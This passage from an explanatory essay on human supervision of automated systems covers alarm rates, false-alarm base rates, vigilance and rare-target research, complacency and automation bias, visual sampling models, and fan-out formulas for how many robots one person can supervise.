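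The guidance sets a target of about one alarm every ten minutes for each operator's console in normal running, on the grounds that an operator takes about ten minutes to assess a problem, correct it and see the process respond. It rates an average above two as poor. It describes an alarm flood as a rate that an operator cannot manage effectively, for example more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and counts the flood as over when the rate drops below five. IChemE's (2021) comparison of two alarm standards likewise gives a limit of fewer than ten in the first ten minutes of an upset. Each of the two operators at Milford Haven had about 125 in ten minutes. At ten minutes per alarm, the 275 alarms would have kept both of them busy for 23 hours.

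These figures are benchmarks for large plants with central control rooms, and the guidance says other industries should adjust them. It also says that operators hardly need alarms while a plant is stable, and that most alarm systems fail during an upset, when they would be most useful. In an alarm flood, operators are expected to give up on the alarms and look for the cause some other way.

Engineers can reduce the number of alarms by fixing the few that repeat needlessly or by setting wider limits. Operators can also temporarily hide, or "shelve", a nuisance alarm. Wider limits and shelving both make it more likely that operators will get no alarm for a real problem, while tighter limits bring back the excess alarms. An alarm set at 40% of rated load would have sounded before FirstEnergy's first line failed, but it would also have sounded for many healthy lines on any busy afternoon.

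### When most alarms are false

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if real hazards are rare. Suppose that 1 check in 10,000 involves a real hazard, and that the detector catches 99% of real hazards but raises an alarm in 1% of harmless cases. In a million checks, the 100 real hazards produce 99 alarms and the 999,900 harmless cases produce 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1 in 100, are real.

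If a share *b* of checks involve a hazard, and the detector catches a share *d* of those hazards and raises false alarms in a share *f* of harmless cases, then the share of alarms that are real is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). Raising *d* from 99% to 100% hardly changes that share. The false alarm rate matters much more, but it would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000 before half the alarms were real.

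A second detector of the same quality would achieve this if the alarm sounded only when both flagged a case and their errors were independent. If their false alarms had a correlation of 0.5, both would be wrong in about 0.5% of harmless cases, and only about 1 alarm in 50 would be real.

False alarms are especially hard to limit when monitoring relations between components. A detector with a 1% false alarm rate that checked all 4,950 pairs among 100 components once a minute would raise about 50 false alarms a minute. Limiting them to one every ten minutes would require a false alarm rate of one in 49,500 checks.

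People respond less often to alarms they expect to be false. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) interrupted students with alarms during a demanding task. About nine in ten students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. Anyone who did this when only 1 alarm in 100 was real would miss nearly all the real hazards, though the experiment did not test alarms that unreliable. The IChemE Safety Centre similarly warns from industrial practice that operators who get too many routine alarms stop believing them and habitually ignore them.

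The effect is not universal. Wickens and colleagues (2009) studied 495 alerts of possible collisions at US air traffic control centres, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but the researchers found no evidence that they ignored real ones or responded to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. However, they could check each alert against the radar picture, and more than half of the alerts were real. Someone supervising a hundred connected programs may have nothing similar to check against.

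### Displays of relations between components

In a Bar-Ilan University thesis, *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams*, Elmaliah (2004) tested a display that shows the relations among robots that have to work together. Operators usually had to use live camera pictures from each robot to judge how well the robots were coordinating. Elmaliah's "relation tool" draws each robot as a coloured dot and joins the dots with lines. When coordination is good, the dots form a known shape, so an operator can see at a glance when something is wrong.

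In one test, two robot dogs pushed a bar across the floor. One robot worked automatically, while the operator controlled the other and tried to keep the two level. A tool displayed a line between two dots, which tilted if either robot got ahead. Nineteen people tried the task with cameras alone, with the tool alone and with both.

The robots stayed closer to level when people had the tool, with or without the cameras. Results also varied much less between people when they had the tool. The standard deviation was 0.8 degrees with the tool alone and 7.1 with the cameras alone. People finished fastest with only the cameras, although the timing was rough. Elmaliah's explanation is that they could not tell the robots were out of line, so they pushed ahead.

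In a harder test, 25 people each steered the lead robot in a triangle of three along courses with up to two obstacles. The two followers tracked the leader with their own sensors. The tool plotted each follower as a dot showing its angle and distance from the leader, and enlarged the dot if the follower was starting to lose track. A dashed line marked the greatest distance at which a follower could sense the leader, so the operator could slow down before the formation broke.

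On all three courses, followers lost the leader significantly less often when the operator had the tool. They also lost it less often per second, so shorter runs do not explain the improvement. On the easy course, the standard deviation of the number of brief losses fell from 319 with all the cameras to 7 with the tool and only the leader's camera.

On the easy and medium courses, people did best with the tool and one camera. On the difficult course, they did best with the tool and all three cameras, probably because they needed to see the obstacles. In a smaller comparison with seven people, adding the tool to all three cameras led to more collisions with the obstacle on the medium course.

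Elmaliah measured how often coordination failed, but not how many failures operators detected or how quickly. The operators were also steering continuously and had only two or three robots to watch, so the results may not carry over to supervisors whose attention has drifted because the automation nearly always works.

For each new task, a designer has to specify how the tool turns a robot's state into a position on the screen and which shape counts as correct. The position can represent something other than physical location. If robots are sharing work, for example, the height of each dot can show a robot's workload, and a level row means the work is evenly divided.

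A similar display for the two booksellers could have plotted each day's price as a multiple of the previous day's, a ratio that should normally stay close to 1. It would have been easy to program, but designers can specify the correct shape only for an interaction they know about, so somebody would first have had to realize that the two pricing programs were reacting to each other.

A display of relations also needs up-to-date information about the parts and their connections. In 2003, MISO, the regional coordinator responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy's part of the grid, lacked this information. It had a state estimator and a contingency analysis, but considered both still under development. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, the estimator stopped giving usable results at about 12:15 PM because its model still included a line that was out of service. An analyst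 corrected the model but forgot to turn the automatic runs back on before going to lunch.

MISO's staff discovered this at about 2:40 PM, but when they turned the automatic runs back on, the estimator failed again. Its model now included a line in southern Ohio that had shut down at 2:02 PM. That line was in another coordinator's territory and had no significant effect on FirstEnergy's grid, and MISO did not receive its status automatically. An operator mistakenly said the line was in service, and an engineer spent about 20 minutes trying to get a result on that assumption.

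Meanwhile, MISO's ordinary alarms showed FirstEnergy's losses, but only as changes in circuit breakers. An operator had to look up which line each breaker belonged to, and MISO's operators missed the alarms. They learned of the first lost line from a log that evening. The contingency analysis worked again at 3:41 PM, the same minute FirstEnergy lost its third line. It returned to full automatic operation at 4:04 PM, two minutes before the blackout began to spread.

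## Why attention drifts from automation that nearly always works

On the afternoon of the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operators waited for alarms instead of searching their own readings for lost lines. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the Second World War and found them in well-trained, highly motivated people. They still disagree about whether these supervisors are at fault or are dividing limited attention sensibly.

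### Detection over a long watch

British airmen hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching radar screens for small blips. The longer they had been on watch, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies.

Mackworth's clock test, which he published in 1948, was a simplified version of the airmen's job. A pointer moved around a blank dial in equal steps, but occasionally made a double step. Volunteers watched for two hours and reported the double steps. Their detection rate fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that. Later experiments with many other tasks also found this pattern, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. The decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half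 of it comes in the first 15.

Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of 75 years of this research, points out that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. It also describes a 1958 experiment in which 30-second breaks every five minutes made the decline much smaller. Sharpe and Tyndall (2025), in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, argue that perfect vigilance is "fundamentally impossible". That is probably true, but few supervisors need to be perfect, and how much they miss depends heavily on how the work is arranged.

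Experiments on monitoring several displays have had inconsistent results. When Jerison asked people to monitor three displays at once, their detection declined from the first signal onward. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources and found little or no decline over several hours, although people in those experiments missed a fair number of signals throughout. *Vigilance and Target Detection* calls the conflict between these results "perplexing".

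Psychologists also disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory gives two possible reasons for a missed signal. A person may have low sensitivity, meaning that signals and harmless events look alike to them, or a strict criterion, meaning that they need strong evidence before they report anything. In 1963, Broadbent and Gregory concluded that time on watch makes people's criterion stricter, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that it lowers their sensitivity. *The vigilance decrement* gives more weight than either study does to a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while because they look away or daydream. Someone who is daydreaming reports neither real signals nor false ones, which is hard to distinguish in the data from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

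### Rare targets

The double step in the clock test was over almost at once. An airport screener's job is easier in one respect, because the image of a bag stays on the screen until the screener makes a decision. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes this distinction and examines whether people still miss rare targets when they have time to look.

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search pictures of baggage for tools and weapons. People missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, and 30% when only 1 bag in 100 did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Part of it may come from hasty responses more than from failures to see the target, since people who answer "nothing there" hundreds of times in a row get faster at it and sometimes answer before they have finished looking. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts that this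 explains the effect in some circumstances, but describes the effect as very robust and notes that trained radiologists and airport security officers show it too.

People miss a much larger share of targets when the targets are rarer still. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of the items from the 30 kinds that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

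The best summary of the laboratory evidence is a meta-analysis by Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, which combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion, meaning the evidence they needed before reporting one, became stricter by about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Their sensitivity, meaning their ability to tell a target from a harmless object, did not reliably change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because small studies tended to report larger shifts than big ones, a common sign that journals have favored striking results.

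Some arithmetic shows why a stricter criterion can be reasonable. Suppose the evidence in each case varies in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and averages 0 for harmless cases and *d* for targets. If *p* is the share of cases that contain a target, a person who wants to make as few errors as possible should report a target when the evidence exceeds

*d*/2 + ln((1 − *p*)/*p*)/*d*.

If *d* = 3 and half the cases contain a target, the best threshold is 1.5, and the person misses 7% of targets. If 1 case in 100 contains a target, the best threshold rises to about 3.03, and the person misses 51%. In 10,000 cases at that lower rate, the old threshold would produce 7 misses and about 660 false alarms, while the new one would produce 51 misses and 12 false alarms.

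This change makes a person much better at avoiding errors if misses and false alarms are equally harmful. In most supervisory jobs they are not. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold in this example goes back to 1.5. If we assume that the people in Wolfe's experiment had a sensitivity of about 3, they ended up between the two thresholds.

Researchers have found the effect hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempts by Wolfe and colleagues, including making people answer more slowly and having two people search together. Detection of rare targets rose only when they mixed in short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people were told after each answer whether they were right. People were then more willing to report a target in the ordinary trials, which also led to more false alarms.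 *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, published in January 2026, still calls the effect "particularly stubborn".

Feedback helps in those bursts because targets are common in them. Caruso and colleagues found that when targets are rare, feedback after every trial makes the shift in criterion larger. Nearly every message then confirms that the person was right to report nothing, and the person becomes more reluctant to report anything. Many real supervisors get little feedback, so laboratory studies that supply it constantly may overstate the problem.

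### The complacency experiments

In these tasks people searched for targets themselves. A supervisor of automation has a second-hand version of the job, because the machine does the searching and the person looks for what the machine has missed. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well people do this. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer in four 30-minute sessions. They had three tasks at once:

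- keeping a moving target centred by hand
- managing the fuel in a set of tanks
- watching engine gauges, which a program also monitored for faults.

In one experiment, a program corrected most faults, and people had to catch any it missed. For some people, the program consistently corrected either 88% of faults or a little over half. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes. People caught 82% of the missed faults when the rate switched, compared with 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes with the program.

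The people who did badly had programs whose reliability stayed constant. Some of those programs missed nearly half the faults, so simple trust in a good machine would not explain the result. Perhaps people check an automated process until they think they know how it behaves, then check it less. A program whose reliability kept changing would then keep them checking.

A person with a less reliable program can let fewer faults through than a person with a more reliable one, because the person catches more of what the program misses. Suppose the 33% detection rate holds for people with the 88% program. Out of 100 engine faults, the program corrects 88 and the person catches 4 of the other 12, which leaves 8. An alternating program corrects only about 70 on average, but the person catches about 25 of the other 30, which leaves about 5.

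Parasuraman and colleagues then gave people the gauges alone, without the tracking and fuel tasks. People now detected faults very efficiently, and the program's reliability no longer made a difference. Evidently they could see the faults and knew what to do about them, but missed them when other work needed their attention and the program seemed to be handling the gauges well. This result seems to conflict with the clock test, where people had only one thing to watch and still got worse. One likely reason for the difference is that a bad gauge reading stays visible for longer than a double step.

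In the 1993 study the program missed a fault every few minutes, which would be intolerable in a real cockpit. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) therefore let the automation fail just once in a half-hour session. Roughly half the people who also had other tasks missed the failure, and they were more likely to miss it if it came late in the session.

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) tested experienced air traffic controllers with a program that warned of aircraft on a collision course. When the program failed to warn of one conflict, fewer controllers noticed it than when they had to find conflicts without the program. The program had given the controllers a reason to look away from the radar display, and recordings of their eye movements showed that those who missed the conflict had looked at the display less.

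Putting the gauges where people were already looking did not solve the problem. In 1997, Duley and colleagues superimposed the engine gauges on the tracking display, so that anyone steering had both in view, and people missed the program's failures just as before. They were looking at the right part of the screen, but they were using what they saw there to steer. Requiring supervisors to keep a screen in view, or checking their gaze with eye-tracking software, could therefore confirm that they were looking without showing that they would notice anything.

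### What practice and expertise change

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments of the next two decades in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. Similarly, in research on rare targets, Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professional searchers and novices in how far their criterion for reporting a target shifted.

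Some kinds of experience do help. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes work by Fisk and Schneider, who gave people several hundred practice trials until they could recognise a signal almost effortlessly. Their detection then held steady throughout the watch. Other experimenters found that people who first practised with frequent signals later detected more of them, even when signals had become rare. The nearest equivalent for automation is practice with failures. In 2008 Bahner, Hüper and Manzey trained engineering students to use a program that diagnosed faults in a spacecraft's life-support system. Students who had seen the program make mistakes during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than students who had only heard that it might make them.

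All of these methods need a trainer who knows what the signal looks like. Fisk and Schneider could repeat their signal hundreds of times because it was always the same. Ordinary work with a reliable system provides very little such practice, and operators expect a failure less after each uneventful shift.

### Errors of omission and commission

Automation complacency means checking a machine too little. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice or on the absence of an alert, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of omission, a person does nothing about a problem because the machine gave no alert. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice even though other available information shows it is wrong.

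FirstEnergy's operators made errors of omission when they told AEP that they saw no problem because they had no alarms. An error of commission requires a machine that gives advice. They would have made one if a program had told them that a line was out of service and they had rerouted power around it even though its meter showed normal flow.

In 1999, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested students in a simulated flight task. Some students had only gauges, which were always right. Others had the same gauges and a program that usually prompted them when something needed attention. When the program failed to prompt them, students responded to 59% of events, while students without the program responded to 97% of the same events. When the program recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about two times in three, even though they knew the gauges were more reliable.

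Parasuraman and Manzey report that automation bias, like complacency, affects experts, and that training and instructions do not prevent it. It can also affect teams, so adding a second supervisor does not reliably prevent it either. If both people wait for the same alarm, neither will act if it fails to sound. Two supervisors may do worse than one if each assumes that the other is checking.

Complacency and automation bias overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey explain both mainly by attention, but they call for different remedies. A supervisor who rarely checks a machine could check it more often, but one who already looks at the gauges and still trusts the machine over them needs a reason to give the gauges more weight. Bahner and colleagues found signs of this difference when practice with failures made students check more but did much less to stop them from following a wrong diagnosis.

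### How often a supervisor ought to look

Calling someone complacent requires a standard for how much checking would have been enough. The engineer and psychologist John Senders, with Elkind and colleagues, set out the classic standard in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966). The paper treated a supervisor as someone who can attend to one instrument at a time and must decide how often to return to each.

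Senders borrowed a rule from communications engineering. To track a changing quantity, a person must look at least twice in each cycle of its fastest relevant change, so a change with a frequency of *W* cycles per second requires at least 2*W* looks per second. Suppose a pressure gauge can rise, fall and return to its starting point in ten seconds. Someone who looks every ten seconds may catch it at the same point each time and conclude that it is steady. Looking at least every five seconds would let them follow it.

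*Visual sampling processes revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes an experiment in which Senders had five high-school students watch six dials at once, each moving at a different speed, and press a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The last column below comes from the straight line Senders fitted to the students' eye movements.

| Fastest change (cycles per second) | Looks per minute the rule requires | Looks per minute from the students |
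|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 4 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 6 | 13 |
| 0.12 | 14 | 15 |
| 0.20 | 24 | 18 |
| 0.32 | 38 | 23 |
| 0.48 | 58 | 28 |
| All six dials | 144 | 109 |

The rule requires 144 looks a minute, or one every 0.4 seconds with no time for anything else. The students managed about three-quarters of that. They looked at the fast dials more than the slow ones, as the rule requires, but they looked at the slow dials too often and the fast ones too rarely. They may have forgotten what the slow dials showed and gone back to check. People can also see how fast a pointer is moving as well as where it is, which in theory halves the number of looks they need. In an earlier experiment with four dials, people followed the rule much more closely.

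Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 people and modern eye-tracking equipment, and got results very similar to those of Senders. They could also see what each pointer was doing when people looked at it. How likely people were to look at a dial depended on where its pointer was and how fast it was moving, not on a fixed schedule. Senders had suspected this, since it seems natural to look again sooner at a dial that was close to its limit.

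The rule is meant for someone who needs to follow a quantity all the time. Senders and colleagues recognised that most real supervisors instead do what they called check-reading, which is looking only to see whether a quantity is within its limits. Each look takes effort, but a quantity that goes out of limits unseen can do harm, so a check-reader should look when the risk of missing this has grown enough to justify the effort.

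A simple model shows what this means for reliable automation. Suppose each look costs *c* in neglected work, failures begin at random at an average rate of λ per minute, and each minute of unnoticed failure costs *k*. A supervisor who looks every *T* minutes will notice a failure *T*/2 minutes after it begins, on average. The total cost per minute is *c*/*T* + λ*kT*/2, which is lowest when

*T* = √(2*c*/(λ*k*)).

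Suppose each check carries a penalty of 1 and each minute of unnoticed failure a penalty of 10. If the system fails once in 500 minutes on average, checking every 10 minutes gives the lowest average total penalty. If it fails once in 50,000 minutes, or about five weeks of continuous running, the best interval is 100 minutes. A supervisor who keeps perfectly to that interval will take 50 minutes on average to notice a failure. If a failure does its damage after 10 minutes, the supervisor has a 10% chance of seeing it in time.

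### Whether complacency is a fault

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the complacency experiments on the grounds that a person who rarely checks a system that rarely fails may be behaving rationally, and will still miss some failures. A missed failure therefore doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, a researcher would have to work out how often an ideal supervisor would have checked the system, and then show that the person checked less often. Checking more often than the ideal is also a mistake, because other work suffers.

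The 1993 experiments had no standard for how people should have divided their attention. People detected fewer failures when the automation's reliability was constant, but they may have been correctly saving their attention for the other two tasks. In *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, Bagheri and Jamieson calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation and found that it was the same whatever the automation's reliability. They then compared data from an earlier experiment with this standard. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable had monitored it less efficiently than the others, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson concluded that complacency did not explain the poor monitoring, since growing complacency should have made it worse.

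The result partly supports both sides. The people with reliable automation fell short of the best strategy, so a rational policy doesn't fully explain their misses. But their behaviour was changing in the opposite direction from the usual account, in which people check less as their trust grows. A strategy can also be inefficient because people look at the wrong times or too often. Which strategy counts as best depends largely on how heavily the researchers penalise a look and a missed failure, and in a laboratory those penalties are more or less invented.

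Bahner and colleagues found a cleaner way to apply Moray and Inagaki's standard. Their program gave a diagnosis that students could confirm only by checking a known set of readings. A student who accepted the diagnosis without calling up all of them had checked too little, whether or not the diagnosis was right. This measure works because the designers knew exactly which readings could expose an error. By this measure, the students were complacent to some degree, although those who had seen failures in training were less so.

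Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel made a more basic criticism in 2004, arguing that complacency is a folk label that seems to explain an accident but only describes it again. An investigator says that the crew missed the failure because they were complacent, then cites the missed failure as evidence of their complacency. No evidence could disprove this explanation, and accepting it can end an inquiry before anyone asks what the crew were doing instead and why that had seemed more important.

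Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008. They were mainly defending the related concepts of situation awareness, mental workload and trust, but their argument also applies to complacency. A concept is more than a label if researchers can measure it separately from the outcome it is supposed to explain, and if it predicts that outcome. Metzger and Parasuraman's study meets that test for complacency because it recorded both where controllers looked and whether they saw the conflict. Bahner's study also meets it, because it recorded which readings the students called up.

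The criticism still seems right about many accident reports, because investigators seldom have a record of where people looked and hardly ever have a calculation of where they should have looked. It seems wrong about the better experiments, although Duley's result means that even there a count of glances can miss the failure of attention that matters most. The report on the 2003 blackout described how the control room worked and what its staff failed to tell one another, which was more informative than calling them "complacent" would have been.

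This argument matters less than it may seem to the organisation that employs the supervisors, because it will miss failures whichever side is right. Supervisors may mistakenly check too little, or they may check exactly as often as they should and still miss failures, because the best use of one person's attention leaves reliable systems alone for long periods. Blaming them would be unfair in the second case and, judging by Mackworth's attempts at encouragement, not much use in the first.

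### Interaction failures

None of these experiments tested an interaction failure. In each, the machine missed something or a target appeared, and a person who looked in the right place could recognise it. What follows is therefore an inference, though several of the findings support it.

Interaction failures are probably rarer than any of the targets in the experiments. Most of the studies that Caruso and colleagues analysed had targets in 2% to 5% of cases, and even the rarest items in the luggage game appeared repeatedly. A particular combination of programs may go wrong once in several years, or only once. If the prevalence effect continues in the same direction, supervisors will be very reluctant to believe the first signs. No one has measured how far the effect continues, and it may well level off.

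Interaction failures are also less familiar than the signals in these experiments, where the volunteers knew beforehand what a double step or a gun looked like. The methods that helped, such as long practice with one signal or exposure to a program's mistakes, rely on that knowledge. A supervisor could practise with last year's interaction failure, but the next one may involve different parts and look different.

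Eisma and colleagues found that people decide when to look back at a dial partly from what its pointer is doing. When every part stays within its limits, they get no such cue from any dial. Senders and colleagues assumed that instruments vary independently when they calculated the risk of missing something. But in connected systems, one disturbance can make several instruments need attention at once, and a person who can attend to only one at a time will then miss the most.

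Some interaction failures should be easier to notice than this suggests, because people are quite good at detecting conspicuous signals that persist. A paperback's $23 million price stays on the page, and a server overwhelmed by retries shows up as running at full capacity. In such cases, finding the cause may be much harder than noticing that something is wrong.

In laboratory experiments, people grew more reluctant to report rare targets when feedback on every trial confirmed that nothing was there. Similarly, a supervisor who inspects parts one at a time during an interaction failure finds nothing wrong with any of them, and may return to other work more confident in them than before.

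## How many automated systems one person can supervise

Each system a supervisor takes on leaves less attention for the others. Robotics researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of systems one person can supervise effectively, and they estimate it by comparing how long a system can run alone with how long a person needs to correct it. The estimate is reasonable for machines that work independently, but it can be far too high when machines get in each other's way or all need help at once.

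### The fan-out formula

Suppose a robot can run for 9 minutes before its performance becomes unacceptable, and a supervisor then needs 1 minute to restore it. The 9 minutes are the robot's neglect time. The 1 minute is its servicing time, which the research papers call interaction time. The whole cycle lasts 10 minutes and takes up 1 minute of the supervisor's attention, so the supervisor can service ten such robots in turn and get back to the first just as it needs help again. In general,

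fan-out = (neglect time + servicing time) / servicing time = neglect time / servicing time + 1.

Crandall and Cummings (2007), in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, credit this version to Olsen and Goodrich. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, instead take the time a robot keeps making progress after a command and divide it by the servicing time. The two versions agree if the robot keeps working while the person attends to it. A car keeps moving while someone drives it, but its neglect time is close to zero, so one person can drive only one car. A factory robot stands idle while someone sets it up. If setup takes a day and the robot then runs for 90 days, the fan-out is 90 by Olsen and Wood's version and 91 by the other, a difference that hardly matters.

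Neglect time is awkward to measure because it depends on the supervisor as well as the machine. Olsen and Wood first let simulated robots run alone and timed how long they kept making progress, but people actually left the robots alone for much shorter periods. People stepped in early when they saw a robot heading for a dead end, and they gave it short, easy goals because they did not trust it with long ones.

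The formula also leaves no spare time, so the person supervising ten robots in the example is busy every minute of the shift. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites several studies in which people performed significantly worse once they were busy more than about 70% of the time. Keeping to that limit would reduce the ten robots to seven.

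### Time spent waiting

Cummings and Mitchell's main objection was that the formula ignores the time a system spends waiting for a person. It may wait because the supervisor is busy with another system, or because the supervisor has not realised that it needs anything. They added both kinds of waiting to the servicing time:

fan-out = neglect time / (servicing time + waiting time) + 1.

In the example, one minute of waiting per cycle cuts the fan-out from 10 to 9/2 + 1 = 5.5.

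This is a rather severe way to count, because the supervisor does not spend the waiting minute on the waiting robot. Unlike the original, the formula therefore does not follow from a budget of the supervisor's time. Cummings and Mitchell treat waiting as time that should have gone into servicing. They describe the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of exactly how many vehicles a person could manage.

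The waits were measured in a simulation in which 12 people, most with military or flying experience, each supervised four uncrewed aircraft on a bombing mission. The aircraft flew themselves along planned routes. The supervisor had to change the plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions of the planning software, also had to give the orders to arm and fire. The software came in four versions, from a plain table of times to a program that armed and fired by itself unless the supervisor vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that called for a new plan and one with 13.

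Aircraft waited in the queue for an average of 35 seconds, but they waited an average of 264 seconds when the supervisor had not realised that they needed attention. Once a supervisor had selected an aircraft with a problem, solving the problem took an average of 82 seconds. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all this waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as unnoticed only if the supervisor was doing nothing else at the time, so these people were not too busy to notice. Typically, an aircraft circled over its target because the supervisor had forgotten to give the order to fire, or flew into a danger area because the supervisor had not steered it around.

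When Cummings and Mitchell put the waits from the harder session into their formula, the predicted capacity fell by between 36% and 67%, depending on the software. The smallest drop was for the program that armed and fired by itself, so even heavy automation did not prevent the loss. Only three people used each version, too few to rank the versions with any confidence.

One version highlighted periods when several aircraft would need the supervisor at once and recommended changes to the schedule. People became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft, and late in the session they faced long queues of difficult problems. Moving one target's deadline also tended to shift the aircraft's arrival at every later target, so a recommended change sometimes removed one clash and created another.

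Crandall and Cummings tested how well the formulas predict an observable limit. Twelve people sent teams of two, four, six or eight simulated robots into a maze to fetch objects, and had eight minutes to get the robots out. The number of objects collected stopped rising at six robots, and people with six or eight robots left more robots behind than people with two or four. The best team size was therefore between four and six.

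None of the formulas consistently predicted this. The original formula gave a higher fan-out the more robots people had during the measurements. People with two robots kept changing the robots' routes, which made the neglect times short, while people with eight left the robots alone until they reached their goals. The formula that included waiting time gave steadier estimates, but they were too low.

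As the team of robots grew, people spent almost the same time on each robot but got worse at choosing which one to help next. A supervisor with more systems may therefore work as fast as before on each one but choose the wrong one more often.

### Work that one robot makes for another

All these formulas treat the systems as independent. Cummings and Mitchell say so when describing their simulation. Crandall and Cummings include a link between the robots in their diagram of a robot team and note that such links can have a significant impact, but they leave the link out of their analysis because each robot in their study had its own task.

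When systems depend on one another, servicing one can create work on another. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis classify supervisory tasks by how the effort of giving commands grows with the number of robots. They borrow the idea from computer science, which classifies algorithms by how running time grows with the size of the problem.

- **Constant effort.** A supervisor draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves. This takes the same effort for five robots or five hundred.
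- **Effort proportional to the number of robots.** Each robot needs its own route or its own approval before it acts. Twice as many robots take twice as much work, and the fan-out formula applies.
- **Effort that grows faster than the number of robots.** The robots' actions affect one another, so the supervisor has to keep correcting for the effects of earlier corrections.

A supervisor's effort grows fastest with the number of robots when each robot's actions affect the others' tasks, as when two robots push a box. If one robot pushes its corner too far, the box turns. The supervisor moves the other robot forward to straighten it, which shifts the box for the first robot, so that one needs attention again. This extra work arises because both robots are moving the same box, even if each is easy to steer and responds perfectly to every command.

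A little arithmetic shows how quickly such work can use up a supervisor's time. Suppose each of *n* robots needs 1 minute of attention an hour. The fan-out is 59/1 + 1 = 60. Now suppose each pair of robots also needs 6 seconds an hour, because the two sometimes have to be kept out of each other's way. The total in minutes per hour is

*n* + 0.1 × *n*(*n* − 1)/2.

Supervising 10 robots takes 14.5 minutes of each hour, which one person can manage comfortably. Supervising 40 takes 118 minutes, nearly twice the time available. The most one person can supervise is 26 robots, down from 60 when pairs are ignored. In practice, most pairs in a large system would need no attention and a few would need a lot, so the formula shows how the workload grows but would not reliably predict it for any particular fleet.

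Adding a second supervisor helps less when the robots are linked than when they are independent. Sycara and Lewis point out that more people can control more robots if the robots are independent, since each person can take a share. If two people split the 40 linked robots evenly, 400 of the 780 pairs have one robot in each half. The supervisors then have to coordinate over those 400 pairs or leave them unwatched.

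Sycara and Lewis expected this kind of supervision to be extremely difficult even with a few robots, and they concentrated their research on the other two kinds. That was sensible for engineers who wanted workable systems, but it means there is the least research on supervising the systems that interact most.

Robots that coordinate by themselves can keep a supervisor's effort constant as their number grows, but they follow rules that their designers fixed beforehand, so the supervisor may find it hard to make them do anything else. In one of Sycara and Lewis's experiments, 32 people helped a simulated swarm collect information by switching it between general-purpose behaviours. In open terrain they did worse than a simple algorithm written for the task, but in cluttered terrain, people who could select and redirect groups of robots did better.

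### When every system needs help at once

Independence also spreads the requests over time. If 40 vehicles each need one minute of help an hour, they keep one supervisor busy 67% of the time. That is below the 70% limit, and 40 is well below the fan-out of 60. If the requests come at random moments, the average wait is about a minute, because the supervisor is usually free or about to be.

Now suppose something causes all 40 vehicles to request help at the same moment. The supervisor still has 40 minutes of work, but the last vehicle waits 39 minutes and the average wait is 19.5 minutes. Only the timing of the requests has changed, so an owner who judged the workload by the hourly average would still see a supervisor with a third of the hour free.

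Extra staff can shorten the wait. To keep every wait to two minutes or less when all 40 vehicles request help at once, the owner needs 14 supervisors. But in an ordinary hour, each of them would have less than three minutes of work, and people's attention tends to drift when they have so little to do.

The order in which a supervisor handles requests also makes some difference. Sycara and Lewis describe experiments on simulated search-and-rescue robots that reported their own problems. Supervisors did worse when the screen showed only the oldest request than when it showed the whole list. They did better when the screen put the quickest job first than when it put the oldest first. But the quickest job may not be the most urgent if another robot is blocking a doorway, because the time a job takes does not show what else is stuck behind it.

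A waiting vehicle can also create more requests by holding up others. If each request leads to an average of 0.5 more, 40 initial requests eventually become 80. A person running 40 AI agents that all stop for approval when a shared service fails would face a similar queue.

### The San Francisco power cut

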